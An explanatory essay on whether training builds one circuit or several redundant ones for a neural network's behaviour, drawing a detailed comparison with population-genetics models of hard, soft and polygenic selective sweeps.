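# Does training build one circuit for a behaviour or several redundant ones?

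## What it means for a behaviour to have one circuit or several

Researchers can sometimes trace a behaviour that a neural network learned in training to a small part of the network, which they call a circuit. If the behaviour is harmful, they can try to eliminate it by removing the circuit. This works if nothing else in the network can produce the behaviour. If training also built a second mechanism that can produce it, the behaviour may survive, fully or in part.

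Recent experiments on language models support both answers. In *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026) selected the parameters that mattered a great deal for computer code and less for general text, and set them to zero. At a selection threshold of 0.5%, three models that had solved 62.8%, 48.8% and 38.4% of a set of Python problems then solved none. Zeroing an equal number of similar-sized parameters elsewhere left the scores at 59.8%, 47.0% and 32.3%. Zeroing the selected parameters also lowered the first model's score on school mathematics from 81.5 to 18.0.

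Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, were less successful at removing the programming language Perl. They made five edits that suppressed Perl without measurable damage to neighbouring skills, but after further training on just eight examples, every edited model regained at least half of what it had lost. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, sharply reduced harmful answers by deleting a tiny share of a model's parameters, but retraining on harmful examples largely brought the answers back. A model cannot learn a programming language from scratch with eight examples, so most of what Perl requires must still have been in the edited models. It could have been there as a second working mechanism or as one damaged mechanism that a little training could repair, and the recovery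 is consistent with both.

### Networks, circuits and ablation

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula. Its adjustable numbers are the weights, and a modern language model has billions of them. Training begins with random weights and a loss, which is a number that measures how badly the network predicts its training data. Gradient descent, the standard training method, works out for every weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

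new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss for that weight

Training updates the weights many thousands of times, each time strengthening whatever combination of weights lowers the loss. The update rule has no term for how many mechanisms a task should have.

Most current language models are transformers, and circuit researchers mostly picture them the way *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector starts the token's residual stream, a running total that every later layer adds to. An attention layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, each copying information from one token's position to another's. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer is a block of simple units, called neurons,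 that transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the total into a score for every possible next token.

Two attention heads can add the same information to the residual stream, and the total does not show which head it came from.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defined a circuit as a subgraph of a network, made up of a set of features, such as a detector for curves in an image, and the weighted connections between them. In work on transformers, the nodes are usually attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge joins two components when the later one reads what the earlier one added to the residual stream. A circuit for a behaviour is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out that behaviour.

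To find out whether a component belongs to a circuit, researchers ablate it. They switch it off, or replace its output with an uninformative one, and see what changes. The replacement can be

- zero (zero ablation),
- the component's average output over a dataset (mean ablation), or
- the output the component gave on some other input (resample ablation).

The choice of replacement value affects the result. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero is not a special value for the layers that read it. The mean can be just as artificial. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, repeats an example of Neel Nanda's: if the joint activity of two neurons always lies on a circle, their mean is the centre, a state the network never produces. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) argues for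 resampling on similar grounds, because zeros and means both push a model too far from activations it could really have. Such values can disrupt layers that had nothing to do with the behaviour, which makes the ablated component look more important than it is.

Resampling also allows a controlled comparison. To find the components that identify a landmark, a researcher can run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replace one component's output with its output from a run on "The Louvre is in". The two prompts share their language and grammar, so only the landmark differs. However, the measured effect is noisy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) drew replacements from 15 other prompts and found that the effect varied a good deal between replacements.

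### Necessity and sufficiency

A circuit is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the behaviour persists with the circuit alone. Ablating the circuit tests necessity, and ablating its complement (the rest of the model) tests sufficiency. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour on its own.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two experiments for testing a single component, both of which use a clean prompt and a corrupted one. Noising copies the component's activation (its output on a given input) from the corrupted run into the clean run, to see whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising copies the clean activation into the corrupted run, to see whether the behaviour returns. Their example is an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron turns the pair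 into "Prize". Noising either component breaks the completion, so both are necessary. Denoising the neuron alone restores it, because the neuron's clean activation already reflects the head's output. Denoising the head alone does not restore it, because the word "Peace" is still missing.

So neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other. Orgad and colleagues describe their finding as "necessity but not sufficiency": deleting the chosen weights severely impairs the model's ability to give harmful answers, but zeroing all the other weights breaks the model. When circuits are redundant, a circuit can be sufficient but not necessary, because the model can also perform the behaviour without it. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), which studies small sets of weights that predict each token from the one before it, notes in its appendix that other parameters in the model might recreate the same predictions.

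Ordinary circuit searches tend to miss the second mechanism. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains why by sorting the junctions in a circuit into three types. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. The smallest circuit with full faithfulness contains every input to the AND and ADDER gates but only one input to each OR gate, so a search that rewards small, faithful circuits favours leaving out the other OR inputs. Chen and colleagues therefore also score completeness, which requires the model to fail at the task once the circuit is removed.

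Removing a behaviour is harder than finding a circuit sufficient to produce it, because the edit has to block every working route from input to output, while a sufficient circuit needs to contain only one. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) reports an early search for such edits, in which cutting 12 edges lowered a model's average toxicity score on toxic prompts from 0.458 to 0.328.

### Two components in four arrangements

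Suppose that two components, A and B, produce an output of 10 in the intact network. Four different arrangements can lie behind that number.

| Arrangement | Intact | A removed | B removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B each supply half | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Either alone is enough | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B acts only when A is gone | 10 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 7 |

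The interaction is the loss from removing both components minus the sum of the losses from removing each one alone. In the last row, B replaces 70% of the missing contribution, the rate Heimersheim and Nanda quote from McGrath and colleagues for compensation in a real model.

Removing B alone changes nothing in three of the four rows, so that experiment cannot distinguish a useless component from a spare one. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that activations and gradients can also fail to distinguish them. They constructed a case in which a dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model, so no score built from those measurements can separate the two.

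Where either component is enough, one-at-a-time ablation does worse still, and a researcher would rule out both A and B. Philosophers of causation call this overdetermination. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it together, though either alone would have broken it. The last row is preemption: Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle had she missed. A researcher could then underrate A, because removing it causes a drop of only 3 even though A was producing the whole effect. Gong and colleagues report that ablating three heads that help to supply a name in the small language model GPT-2 lowers the model's margin for the right name by only 0.28 out of 2.57, because backup heads compensate.

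If B compensated perfectly, the last row would read 10, 10, 10, 0, the same as the row above it, and even removing both components would not distinguish the two arrangements. They would still differ in the intact network, where B is active if either component is enough and inactive if it is only a backup. Denoising also distinguishes them. Restoring B's clean activation in a corrupted run recovers the output if either component is enough, but has no effect if B is only a backup, because B is inactive in the clean run too.

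The general remedy is to measure B again after removing A. B's effect then stays at 0 in the first row and at 5 in the second, but rises from 0 to 10 in the third and from 0 to 7 in the fourth. Testing every combination this way takes many measurements. GPT-2's smallest version has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs, and a behaviour with two backups would require testing triples. Gong and colleagues reduce the number of measurements by starting with a set of components already suspected of contributing to the behaviour, removing the whole set, and scoring each remaining head by how much its effect grows.

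It is unclear how often networks contain the third arrangement. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so if A and B each supplied 10, the total would be 20. The output would stay at 10 only if some later step levelled off. Mueller argued that several causes of one effect in a network will usually add up, so each remains detectable. Mueller also wrote that, as of 2024, researchers had found preemption in large language models but no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination.

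The choice of measure can make a behaviour look redundant, though. Suppose the experimenter records only whether the model's answer is right, and any output above 4 counts as right. The second row, where A and B each supply half, then becomes right, right, right, wrong, and so does the third. Anyone claiming redundancy therefore needs to say how they measured the behaviour.

### Redundancy and its look-alikes

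Redundancy means that two or more mechanisms can each support a behaviour, so the behaviour survives the loss of one. The last two rows of the table meet this definition, though the fourth meets it only in part because the backup is imperfect. Several other situations produce similar evidence.

A single mechanism may span many components. Olah and colleagues found that networks often spread one feature across many neurons, presumably to fit more features into a limited number of units. If a hundred neurons each carry one per cent of a signal, losing any one of them has little effect, so the network looks robust. But no smaller group of these neurons can do the whole job, and removing fifty halves the signal. Ablating larger and larger groups reveals this arrangement, because the signal falls in proportion to the number of neurons removed.

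A single mechanism may also have several descriptions. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 15 circuits from each of five models for one simple copying task, varying only how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits differed in structure. But the connections that appeared only for rare words also helped with common ones, and in the four larger models a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the computation was the same throughout and that the search algorithm produced a different description of it each time. The distinction between one mechanism and several is not perfectly sharp, since part of their explanation is that computation can route around many individual connections, which is redundancy on a small scale.

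A behaviour can also have separate mechanisms for separate inputs. As a check on their method, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two cues, one telling the model to copy a token from the prompt and the other to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised list. In six of the trained models, ablation confirmed that the two rules used different groups of components. Neither group can replace the other. If the two cues were equally common, removing either group would cut average accuracy from 100% to about 50%, matching the row in which A and B each supply half. Scoring each cue separately would show that the model fails completely under one cue and is unaffected under the other. Someone trying to delete a harmful ability would still have to remove both mechanisms, because removing one leaves the ability in place wherever the other applies.

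When different parts can do the same job, biologists call this form of redundancy degeneracy. In 2001, Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally distinguished it from redundancy among identical parts. A second mechanism is harder to find when it differs from the first, because knowing what the first looks like gives little help in recognising it.

Genetics is a useful comparison because natural selection, like gradient descent, builds traits by accumulating small improvements, with no plan for how many parts should contribute to each one. A trait can end up depending on one genetic variant, on several interchangeable ones, or on slight shifts at many genes. Geneticists have mathematical models of when to expect each outcome, and they know from long experience how hard the outcomes are to tell apart in real data.

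## How natural selection establishes a trait

A mutation changes the DNA of one individual. The genetic models describe how far that individual's descendants spread through the population, and whether the descendants of individuals with other mutations spread alongside them.

A locus is a place in the genome, and an allele is one of the DNA variants that an individual can carry there. Pennings (2007), in *Models of adaptation and speciation*, gives the example of a gene in the malaria parasite *Plasmodium falciparum*, where changing one DNA letter from g to a makes the parasite partly resistant to the drug pyrimethamine. The g and a versions are two alleles of one locus. A haplotype is the sequence of alleles along a stretch of one chromosome, and it shows the genetic background on which a mutation arose. An allele's frequency is its share of all the copies of that locus in the population,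 and the allele reaches fixation when its frequency is 100%.

The selection coefficient, s, measures an allele's advantage. If s is 0.1, carriers leave 10% more offspring than non-carriers on average. Allele frequencies also change by chance, because some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others. This is genetic drift, and it is most likely to eliminate an allele that has just appeared.

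Pennings shows how dangerous with a small calculation. Suppose every individual has either two offspring or none, and carriers of a new allele have two with probability 0.55 instead of 0.5. Their average is 1.1, so s is 0.1. The first carrier's line dies out at once with probability 0.45. Otherwise it dies out later if both offspring's lines do. The total chance of loss, L, therefore satisfies

L = 0.45 + 0.55 × L²

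The solution is L = 0.82, so an allele with a 10% advantage still disappears about four times out of five. Pennings expects most real advantages to be below 1%. By a standard approximation, the chance of fixation is about 2s, so fewer than 2% of such mutations would become fixed.

A population that adapts through new mutations may thus have to wait for many of them to arise. The population mutation rate, Θ, measures how often they do. For organisms with one set of chromosomes, Θ = 2 × N × u, where u is the chance per generation that an individual acquires the mutation and N is the effective population size, which is the number of individuals adjusted for uneven reproduction. At Θ = 0.01, the mutation arises about once in 200 generations.

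### One copy takes over

Maynard Smith and Haigh (1974), in *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene*, analysed a hard sweep, in which all carriers of a favourable allele descend from a single mutant. If the mutant's allele survives its first generations, it spreads almost exponentially and slows only when few non-carriers are left to replace.

The descendants also inherit the DNA around the mutation. Neutral alleles that were next to it on the first mutant's chromosome therefore become more common, an effect called hitch-hiking, and the alternatives to them become rare. Recombination, the exchange of DNA between chromosomes during reproduction, preserves some of the alternatives by moving them onto chromosomes that carry the favourable allele. Maynard Smith and Haigh estimated that an alternative allele keeps a fraction (c/s) × ln N of its former frequency, where c is the chance of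 recombination between the two sites. With c = 0.001, s = 0.1 and a population of a million, that is 14%. Stronger selection finishes the sweep sooner and leaves less time for recombination, so it removes variation from a longer stretch of DNA.

### Several copies take over together

An allele may already be present when it becomes useful. Hermisson and Pennings (2005), in *Soft sweeps*, compared adaptation from this standing variation with adaptation from new mutations. They found that standing variation greatly raises the chance that a weakly advantageous allele will become fixed. A single new copy of such an allele would probably be lost by chance, but fifty copies are much less likely to all be lost.

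The number of copies present depends on how much the allele harmed its carriers beforehand. A resistance mutation that harms the parasite when the drug is absent will be rare when the drug arrives, so it needs a large advantage to spread. Pennings explains that its success depends on the ratio of the later advantage to the earlier disadvantage.

A sweep is soft if the final population is made up of descendants of several copies of the beneficial mutation. Standing variation does not guarantee a soft sweep, since the descendants of one copy may still outcompete the rest. Even in a soft sweep, the copies may all descend from one older mutation rather than having arisen separately.

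Mutation can also produce the same allele again while the first copy is still spreading. Pennings and Hermisson (2006), in *Soft Sweeps II*, calculated how often a sample of n carriers includes more than one origin. They traced the carriers' ancestry backwards. At each step, either two lines of descent meet in a common ancestor or one line reaches the mutation that founded it. With k lines left, the chance of a meeting is proportional to k × (k − 1) and the chance of reaching a mutation to k × Θ. Both chances also depend on how common the allele was at the time, but in nearly the same way, so this cancels. The next event is therefore a meeting with probability (k − 1)/(k − 1 + Θ).

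The sample has a single origin only if all n − 1 events are meetings. Multiplying their probabilities and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of a soft sweep:

P(more than one origin) = 1 − [1/(1 + Θ)] × [2/(2 + Θ)] × … × [(n − 1)/(n − 1 + Θ)]

For ten carriers, this is 3% at Θ = 0.01, 24% at Θ = 0.1 and 90% at Θ = 1. Sample size matters much less than Θ. With twenty carriers, the figure at Θ = 0.1 rises only to 29%. The formula gives an upper bound because it doesn't account for the falling number of non-carriers left to mutate as the allele spreads. The bound is close when selection is strong and the sweep is recent. In Pennings and Hermisson's (2006) simulations in *Soft Sweeps III*, about 95% of sweeps at Θ = 1 were soft, which matches the formula's value for twenty carriers.

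The selection coefficient, s, does not appear in the formula because its two effects roughly cancel. Stronger selection shortens the sweep, which leaves less time for a second mutation, but it also gives each new copy a better chance of surviving. In an example from *Soft Sweeps II*, the effective population is two million, Θ is 0.01 and s is 0.00025. The sweep lasts about 55,000 generations, during which the mutation recurs about 276 times. Each new copy has roughly a 0.05% chance of surviving, so the expected number of survivors is 0.14. If selection is ten times stronger, the sweep takes about 7,400 generations and the mutation recurs 37 times, but each copy is ten times as likely to survive, so the expected number is 0.18. The small increase comes mostly from copies that arise late and stay too rare to show up in a sample.

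This cancellation depends on the risk that new copies are lost by chance. In *The classical hitchhiking model with continuous mutational pressure and purifying selection*, Stephan (2021) used a partly deterministic model of an infinite population and found that the ratio of the mutation rate to the selection coefficient does characterise soft sweeps with several origins. The two results probably differ because an infinite population has no drift to eliminate rare copies.

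Whether a sweep counts as soft also depends on where the sample comes from. *Selection plays the hand it was dealt* (McCoy and Akey, 2017) describes the ability to digest milk in adulthood. Selection favoured separate mutations for this trait in Africa and Europe, so the sweep looks hard within each region but soft across the world.

In a soft sweep, a trait spreads through a population from several origins, but no individual gains a backup for it. A parasite with one set of chromosomes has one copy of the resistance gene, whichever mutation it came from, and disabling that copy would make the parasite vulnerable again. An individual can have a backup only if different loci can produce the same trait.

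### Small shifts at many loci

Many traits depend on a large number of loci, each with a small effect. Suppose 1,000 loci influence height, each copy of a height-increasing allele adds one millimetre, and everyone has two copies of every locus. Raising the frequency of each of these alleles by one percentage point increases average height by two centimetres. No allele has come near fixation, and the change at any one locus is hard to distinguish from drift.

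This is polygenic adaptation. *Genetic architecture and selective sweeps after polygenic adaptation to distant trait optima* (Stetter, Thornton and Ross-Ibarra, 2018) lists it as a third mode of adaptation, beside hard and soft sweeps. Jonathan Pritchard, Joseph Pickrell and Graham Coop drew the same three-way distinction for human evolution in 2010.

The shifts in allele frequency stay small because the trait has a best value. While the population's average is below that value, selection favours every allele that increases the trait. Once the average reaches it, a further increase is no longer an advantage, so selection stops making these alleles more common, even if they are still rare.

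Barghi and Schlötterer (2020), in *Distinct Patterns of Selective Sweep and Polygenic Adaptation in Evolve and Resequence*, simulated selection in fruit fly populations with 100 relevant loci, with each favoured allele starting at a frequency of 5%. When each allele had its own independent advantage, the frequencies kept rising, and in populations of 450 flies many were above 90% from generation 60 onwards. When the alleles instead contributed to a trait with a best value, the population reached that value at about generation 40, and in larger populations the frequencies then levelled off. The flies had more useful alleles than they needed, so a population that lost some by drift could still reach the best value with others. As a result, replicate populations reached the same trait value with partly different sets of alleles.

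Polygenic adaptation can include sweeps. In one simulation by Stetter and colleagues, 72% of the mutations that reached fixation did so fast enough to count as sweeps, and most of those came from standing variation. But the trait's new optimum was almost 90 standard deviations from the old one, a distance that small shifts in allele frequency could hardly have covered.

### When any one locus is enough

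Höllinger, Pennings and Hermisson (2019), in *Polygenic adaptation*, built a model that can produce anything from a single sweep to tiny shifts at many loci. An individual with no mutation is vulnerable. A mutation at any one of L loci makes it fully resistant, and further mutations add nothing. Resistance is harmful until the environment changes, and beneficial afterwards.

Adaptation begins with a random phase, while resistant individuals are rare. The model follows only the lineages of mutants that escape chance loss. At each locus, new lineages of this kind arise at rate Θ × s, where Θ is now the population mutation rate of that locus. Every existing lineage splits in two at rate s. If locus i has kᵢ lineages, the chance that the next event happens there is

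(kᵢ + Θᵢ) / (sum of k + Θ over all loci)

The selection coefficient multiplied every rate, so it has cancelled. In the process that remains, loci that are ahead tend to stay ahead. If there are eleven loci with Θ = 0.01 each, and one has just gained the first successful lineage, the next event falls on another locus with probability 0.10/1.11, or 9%. Once the leader has ten lineages and the others still have none, the probability is 1%. With 101 loci at Θ = 1 each, the event after the first lineage falls on another locus 98% of the time, and no locus gets a lasting lead.

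The deterministic phase begins when the successful mutations have become common enough for drift to be negligible. If pᵢ is the frequency of the mutation at locus i and R is the resistant share of the population, then

growth of pᵢ = s × pᵢ × (1 − R)

At any moment, every mutation's frequency grows by the same percentage, since s and R are the same for all of them, so the ratio between any two frequencies stays fixed. If one mutation enters this phase at 1% and another at 0.1%, the first remains ten times as common as the second. When 95% of the population is resistant, the two mutations are at 94.5% and 9.4%, provided that they combine at random in individuals. Stronger selection would get them to these same frequencies sooner. Parallel paths through some simple neural networks grow by an equation of much the same form.

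The factor 1 − R slows the spread of both mutations, and it arises because the loci are redundant. A mutation helps its carrier only in competition with vulnerable individuals, and those become scarcer whichever locus the resistance comes from. The leading mutation can therefore halt the other at 9.4% without interacting with it directly. If the two mutations had conferred separate benefits, each would have been limited only by its own frequency, and both would have reached fixation. At s = 0.1, the rarer one would have been only about 23 generations behind.

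### The background mutation rate

The pattern at the end of adaptation depends mainly on how much the other loci compete with the leading one. Höllinger and colleagues measure this competition with the background mutation rate, the sum of Θ over all the other loci. When all L loci mutate equally often, it is (L − 1) × Θ. Early on, the leading locus's first lineage multiplies at rate s, while the other loci together produce new lineages at s times the background rate. If the background rate is below 1, the leading locus usually gets far ahead, and if it is above 1, at least one other locus probably catches up.

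The extremes require values far from 1:

- Below about 0.1, one locus completes a sweep and the others contribute almost nothing.
- Between about 0.1 and 100, several loci undergo partial sweeps of very unequal size. Even at 10, one locus usually stands out, with a frequency above 50%.
- Above about 100, no locus dominates. If the trait has many loci, each shifts only slightly.

For two loci, the model's equations give an average ratio of the lower frequency to the higher of 9% at a background rate of 0.1, 39% at 1, 72% at 10 and 90% at 100. Simulations of 10,000 individuals agreed with the theory, and changing s from 0.01 to 0.1 made almost no difference. The number of loci mattered little as long as the background rate stayed the same.

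The outcomes differ greatly in how well resistance would survive the loss of a locus. The frequencies below are illustrative, and in each case 95% of individuals are resistant before the loss.

| Final frequencies | Resistant after disabling the most common mutation |
|---|---|
| One locus at 95% | 0% |
| Three loci at 80%, 50% and 50% | 75% |
| 100 loci at just under 3% each | 94.8% |

In the last row, about 80% of individuals carry two or more resistance mutations, so they have at least one spare. The spares accumulated because many mutations were spreading at once and recombination brought them together in the same individuals. Natural selection did not favour the spares, since a second mutation adds nothing to fitness in this model.

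The background rate also differs from the single-locus Θ that governs soft sweeps. With 100 loci at Θ = 0.01 each, the background rate is about 1, so several loci may share the adaptation. But at any one of those loci, ten sampled carriers would all have inherited the same original mutation about 97% of the time.

### How far the model reaches

Höllinger and colleagues also tested a weaker assumption than full redundancy. In one version, a single mutation gave half the benefit and two gave all of it. At low background rates, two loci then swept instead of one. The same thresholds applied when the background rate was calculated as (L − 2) × Θ, which leaves out the two loci that the trait now required and counts only those that offer a real alternative.

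The starting frequencies matter more. Because the deterministic phase preserves ratios, any inequality at the end must come from the random phase or the initial state. Some other models ignore drift and start each allele at the frequency where mutation and selection balance. These models predict small shifts over a much wider range of conditions, and so did Höllinger and colleagues' model when they gave it similarly even starting frequencies. In nature, mixing between previously separate populations could make starting frequencies this even. Unequal effects across loci make sweeps more likely.

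The thresholds describe the population just after it has adapted. Drift then continues to remove rare alleles, and where loci differ in effect, a few loci of large effect may gradually replace many of small effect, so a population can adapt through many loci and later depend on only a few.

Small shifts are also harder to obtain than you would expect from the number of genes. Höllinger and colleagues estimate that Θ for one locus is plausibly at most about 0.01 in humans and 0.1 in fruit flies, at least for mutations that create a new function. A background rate of 100 would require about 10,000 interchangeable loci in humans, or 1,000 in flies. They doubt that most traits have so many, although studies of traits such as human height suggest that very many loci contribute. Geneticists still disagree about how common each mode is.

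## What geneticists found when they tried to tell the modes apart

Geneticists usually have to infer how a trait spread from the DNA of individuals living today. Since the mid-2010s, two groups have disagreed about how much they can infer this way. Dmitri Petrov's group at Stanford University reported that soft sweeps are common in fruit flies and in HIV. Jeffrey Jensen's group at Arizona State University replied that the same data fit hard sweeps, or even no selection.

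*On the unfounded enthusiasm for soft selective sweeps II* (Harris, Sackman and Jensen, 2018) summarises a theoretical objection that Jensen set out in 2014. In a soft sweep from new mutations, the later copy must be as fit as the first, or the fitter copy replaces the other. A 10% difference in fitness multiplies the ratio between two variants about 17-fold in 30 generations. Even identical mutations will usually differ in overall fitness, since each arises on a chromosome with its own set of other mutations. By this argument, such soft sweeps are most plausible in viruses that mutate and recombine quickly.

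### Fruit flies

Three cases of recent adaptation in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* are well understood, and all three are soft sweeps. Resistance to common pesticides came from several mutations in the gene *Ace* that arose separately on different genetic backgrounds. Resistance to DDT came from repeated insertions of mobile DNA at the gene *Cyp6g1*. An insertion in a third gene, *CHKov1*, makes flies more resistant to a virus and was already present at low frequency in Africa before it spread elsewhere.

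Garud, Messer and colleagues (2015), in *Recent Selective Sweeps in North American Drosophila melanogaster*, searched for further cases in 145 fly strains from North Carolina. They compared the strains in windows of 400 variable positions, each about 10,000 DNA letters long. Two strains rarely match over that length by chance, so a haplotype that many strains share suggests a recent sweep. If p₁ is the frequency of the most common haplotype in a window, p₂ that of the next, and so on, then

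H1 = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

H12 = (p₁ + p₂)² + p₃² + …

H2 = H1 − p₁²

A high H12 points to a sweep of either kind, and the ratio H2/H1 helps to tell which. If one haplotype has a frequency of 60% and all the others are very rare, H12 is 0.36 and H2/H1 is close to 0. If instead two haplotypes have 30% each, H12 is still 0.36, but H2/H1 is 0.5.

The three known cases had the three highest H12 peaks in the genome. Garud and colleagues examined the top 50 peaks and found several common haplotypes at each. Simulated soft sweeps reproduced these values much more easily than simulated hard sweeps did.

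The weak point was the baseline. Garud and colleagues based their threshold on a neutral model, with constant population size and no selection, in which H12 exceeded 0.0171 only about once per genome. The median H12 across the real genome was 0.0155, so an ordinary stretch of fly DNA came close to a value that was rare in the model. They attributed the mismatch to selection, a poor model of the population's history, or both, and relied on the most extreme peaks to be safe.

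Harris and colleagues simulated a more complicated history, in which African and European flies founded the North American population and numbers fell sharply along the way. They drew the uncertain parameters from their whole plausible range. More than 53% of the time, neutral simulations produced an H12 at least as high as soft sweeps did, and more than 64% of the time, hard sweeps produced an H2/H1 at least as high as soft sweeps did. The observed peaks lay in the extreme tail of the neutral distribution, but a search for the most extreme windows would find such values even without selection. Harris and colleagues also objected to the fixed window size, because recombination inside the window can break up a hard sweep's haplotype so that it looks like several.

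Garud, Messer and Petrov (2021) replied in *Detection of hard and soft selective sweeps from Drosophila melanogaster* that this history fitted the rest of the genome badly. It predicted about half the observed genetic diversity, and sometimes an H12 close to 1, as if the strains were nearly identical. A neutral history that explains the peaks should also explain ordinary windows. They tried 74 variants of the history and found three that roughly matched the typical diversity and H12. Under those three, all 50 peaks had a higher H12 than the value expected once per genome. Most peaks again looked soft, and three or four looked hard. But none of the 74 variants matched all five statistics they checked.

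Johri, Stephan and Jensen (2022), in *Soft selective sweeps*, answered that extreme values cannot make up for a poor null model (a model of what the data would look like without the process in question). Even in a population with no sweeps, 1% of windows will be in the top 1%. Garud and colleagues' simulations also left out harmful mutations and assumed that recombination is equally frequent everywhere. When Johri and colleagues added realistic values for both, simulations without sweeps gave an average H12 close to the observed one. They concluded that hard sweeps, soft sweeps and neutral histories were all consistent with the fly data, so nobody could use those data to choose between them.

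This criticism doesn't undermine the three known cases, because researchers identified the mutations and the backgrounds they arose on. For the other 47 peaks, matching the average H12 removes much of the reason to trust the earlier baselines, but it doesn't show that a neutral model would also produce the peaks. A later scan, *Enrichment of Hard Sweeps on the X Chromosome in Drosophila melanogaster* (2022), used the same statistics and found relatively more hard sweeps on the X chromosome than elsewhere. Theory predicts this because males have only one X, so the population has fewer copies of it in which a useful mutation can arise. The result also suggests that the statistics don't label everything soft, but it doesn't show which baseline is right.

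### Humans

In *Soft Sweeps Are the Dominant Mode of Adaptation in the Human Genome*, Schrider and Kern (2017) trained a machine-learning classifier on simulated DNA and applied it to six human populations. The classifier labelled each stretch of the genome as a hard sweep, a soft sweep, a region near either kind, or neutral. It found 1,927 sweeps and labelled 92.2% of them soft. Hard sweeps made up 4.7% to 6.5% of the sweeps in the three non-African populations and 0.4% to 1.6% in the three African ones. This difference is plausible because the ancestors of non-Africans went through a bottleneck (a sharp fall in numbers) that left them with fewer variants.

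The overall share of soft sweeps was more surprising, given the small human effective population size. McCoy and Akey discuss two possible reasons. A gene may have more sites where a mutation would help than geneticists had assumed. Estimates of population size may also be too low for recent periods, because they rely on genetic diversity, which past bottlenecks strongly reduce.

Harris and colleagues suspected false positives. In Schrider and Kern's own tests, the classifier mislabelled between 4.1% and 6.6% of neutral windows as soft sweeps. Across 16,066 windows, that would produce between 659 and 1,060 false soft sweeps per population, compared with the 1,016 to 1,643 that the classifier had reported before neighbouring windows were merged. In the Peruvian sample, false positives could account for 98% of the total. The calculation assumes that the whole genome is neutral, so the actual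 number of errors could be lower. When Harris and colleagues kept only classifications with a probability of at least 90%, an average of about 18 soft sweeps per population remained. Schrider and Kern had found that soft sweeps still predominated at stricter thresholds, but this is weaker evidence when so few sweeps remain.

The classifier's accuracy also depends on the assumptions in its training simulations. When trained on a population of constant size and tested on data from a realistic African population history, it correctly identified fewer than 5% of very strong hard sweeps and labelled nearly half of them soft. Schrider and Kern used more realistic histories for their actual scan, so this test exaggerates the problem, but nobody knows the true history exactly. The classifier also labelled 47% of hard sweeps soft when selection was weaker than in training.

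One result suggests that the scan did find some real selection. If a gene overlapped a soft sweep, the genes whose proteins physically interact with its protein were 3.3 times as likely to overlap one too as expected by chance. Random errors would not produce that pattern. However, the pattern does not help to tell soft sweeps from hard ones.

### HIV

Each HIV patient carries a separate viral population, and researchers know roughly when selection on it began. Resistance to early drugs evolved quickly in almost everyone, but modern drug combinations often prevent it for years. A better combination may leave less virus replicating, or resistance to it may require several mutations at once. Either would lower the population mutation rate for resistance, Θ, so resistance should evolve less often, and a larger share of the sweeps that do occur should be hard.

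Feder, Rhee and colleagues (2016), in *More effective drugs lead to harder selective sweeps*, tested this prediction on 6,717 patients from studies between 1989 and 2013. They had only one viral sequence per patient, but each sequence has an ambiguous letter wherever the patient's viruses differ noticeably. They could therefore use the number of ambiguous letters as a rough measure of diversity. A hard sweep should reduce this number, while a soft sweep should mostly preserve it.

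Each resistance mutation was associated with about 14% less diversity when the combination included a more effective class of drugs, compared with about 4% with older drugs alone. For treatments that suppressed the virus in 80% of patients, viruses with three resistance mutations had about half as many ambiguous letters as viruses with none, but there was almost no difference for treatments that worked in 50% of patients. Feder, Rhee and colleagues (2017) later reported in *Correction* that they had misidentified resistance mutations in 140 of the sequences. The errors slightly changed some figures but did not substantially change the conclusions.

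Better drugs could reduce diversity in other ways. Harris and colleagues noted that such drugs kill more of the virus, and the resulting bottleneck removes diversity whether the sweep that follows is hard or soft. The drugs may also select more strongly for resistance, so that a hard sweep finishes before recombination can preserve much diversity. In simulations with only hard sweeps, raising the selection coefficient from 0.025 to 0.1 increased the loss of diversity per mutation from 1.3% to 18%. That range includes both figures from the patients.

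Feder, Pennings and Petrov (2021), in *The clarifying role of time series data*, responded with data on how quickly resistance had spread. In 16 of 20 patients who took lamivudine alone in the 1990s, a resistance mutation passed 50% frequency within four weeks, or about 28 viral generations. In that time, a rare mutation only doubles in frequency with a selection coefficient of 0.025 and increases about 15-fold with 0.1. Both increases are far too small if the mutation starts from a few copies. Simulations matched the observed speed and regularity only when the selection coefficient was around 1 and the population mutation rate was above about 0.1. Hard sweeps that fast would have removed much of the viral diversity, so they are a poor explanation for resistance to the early drugs.

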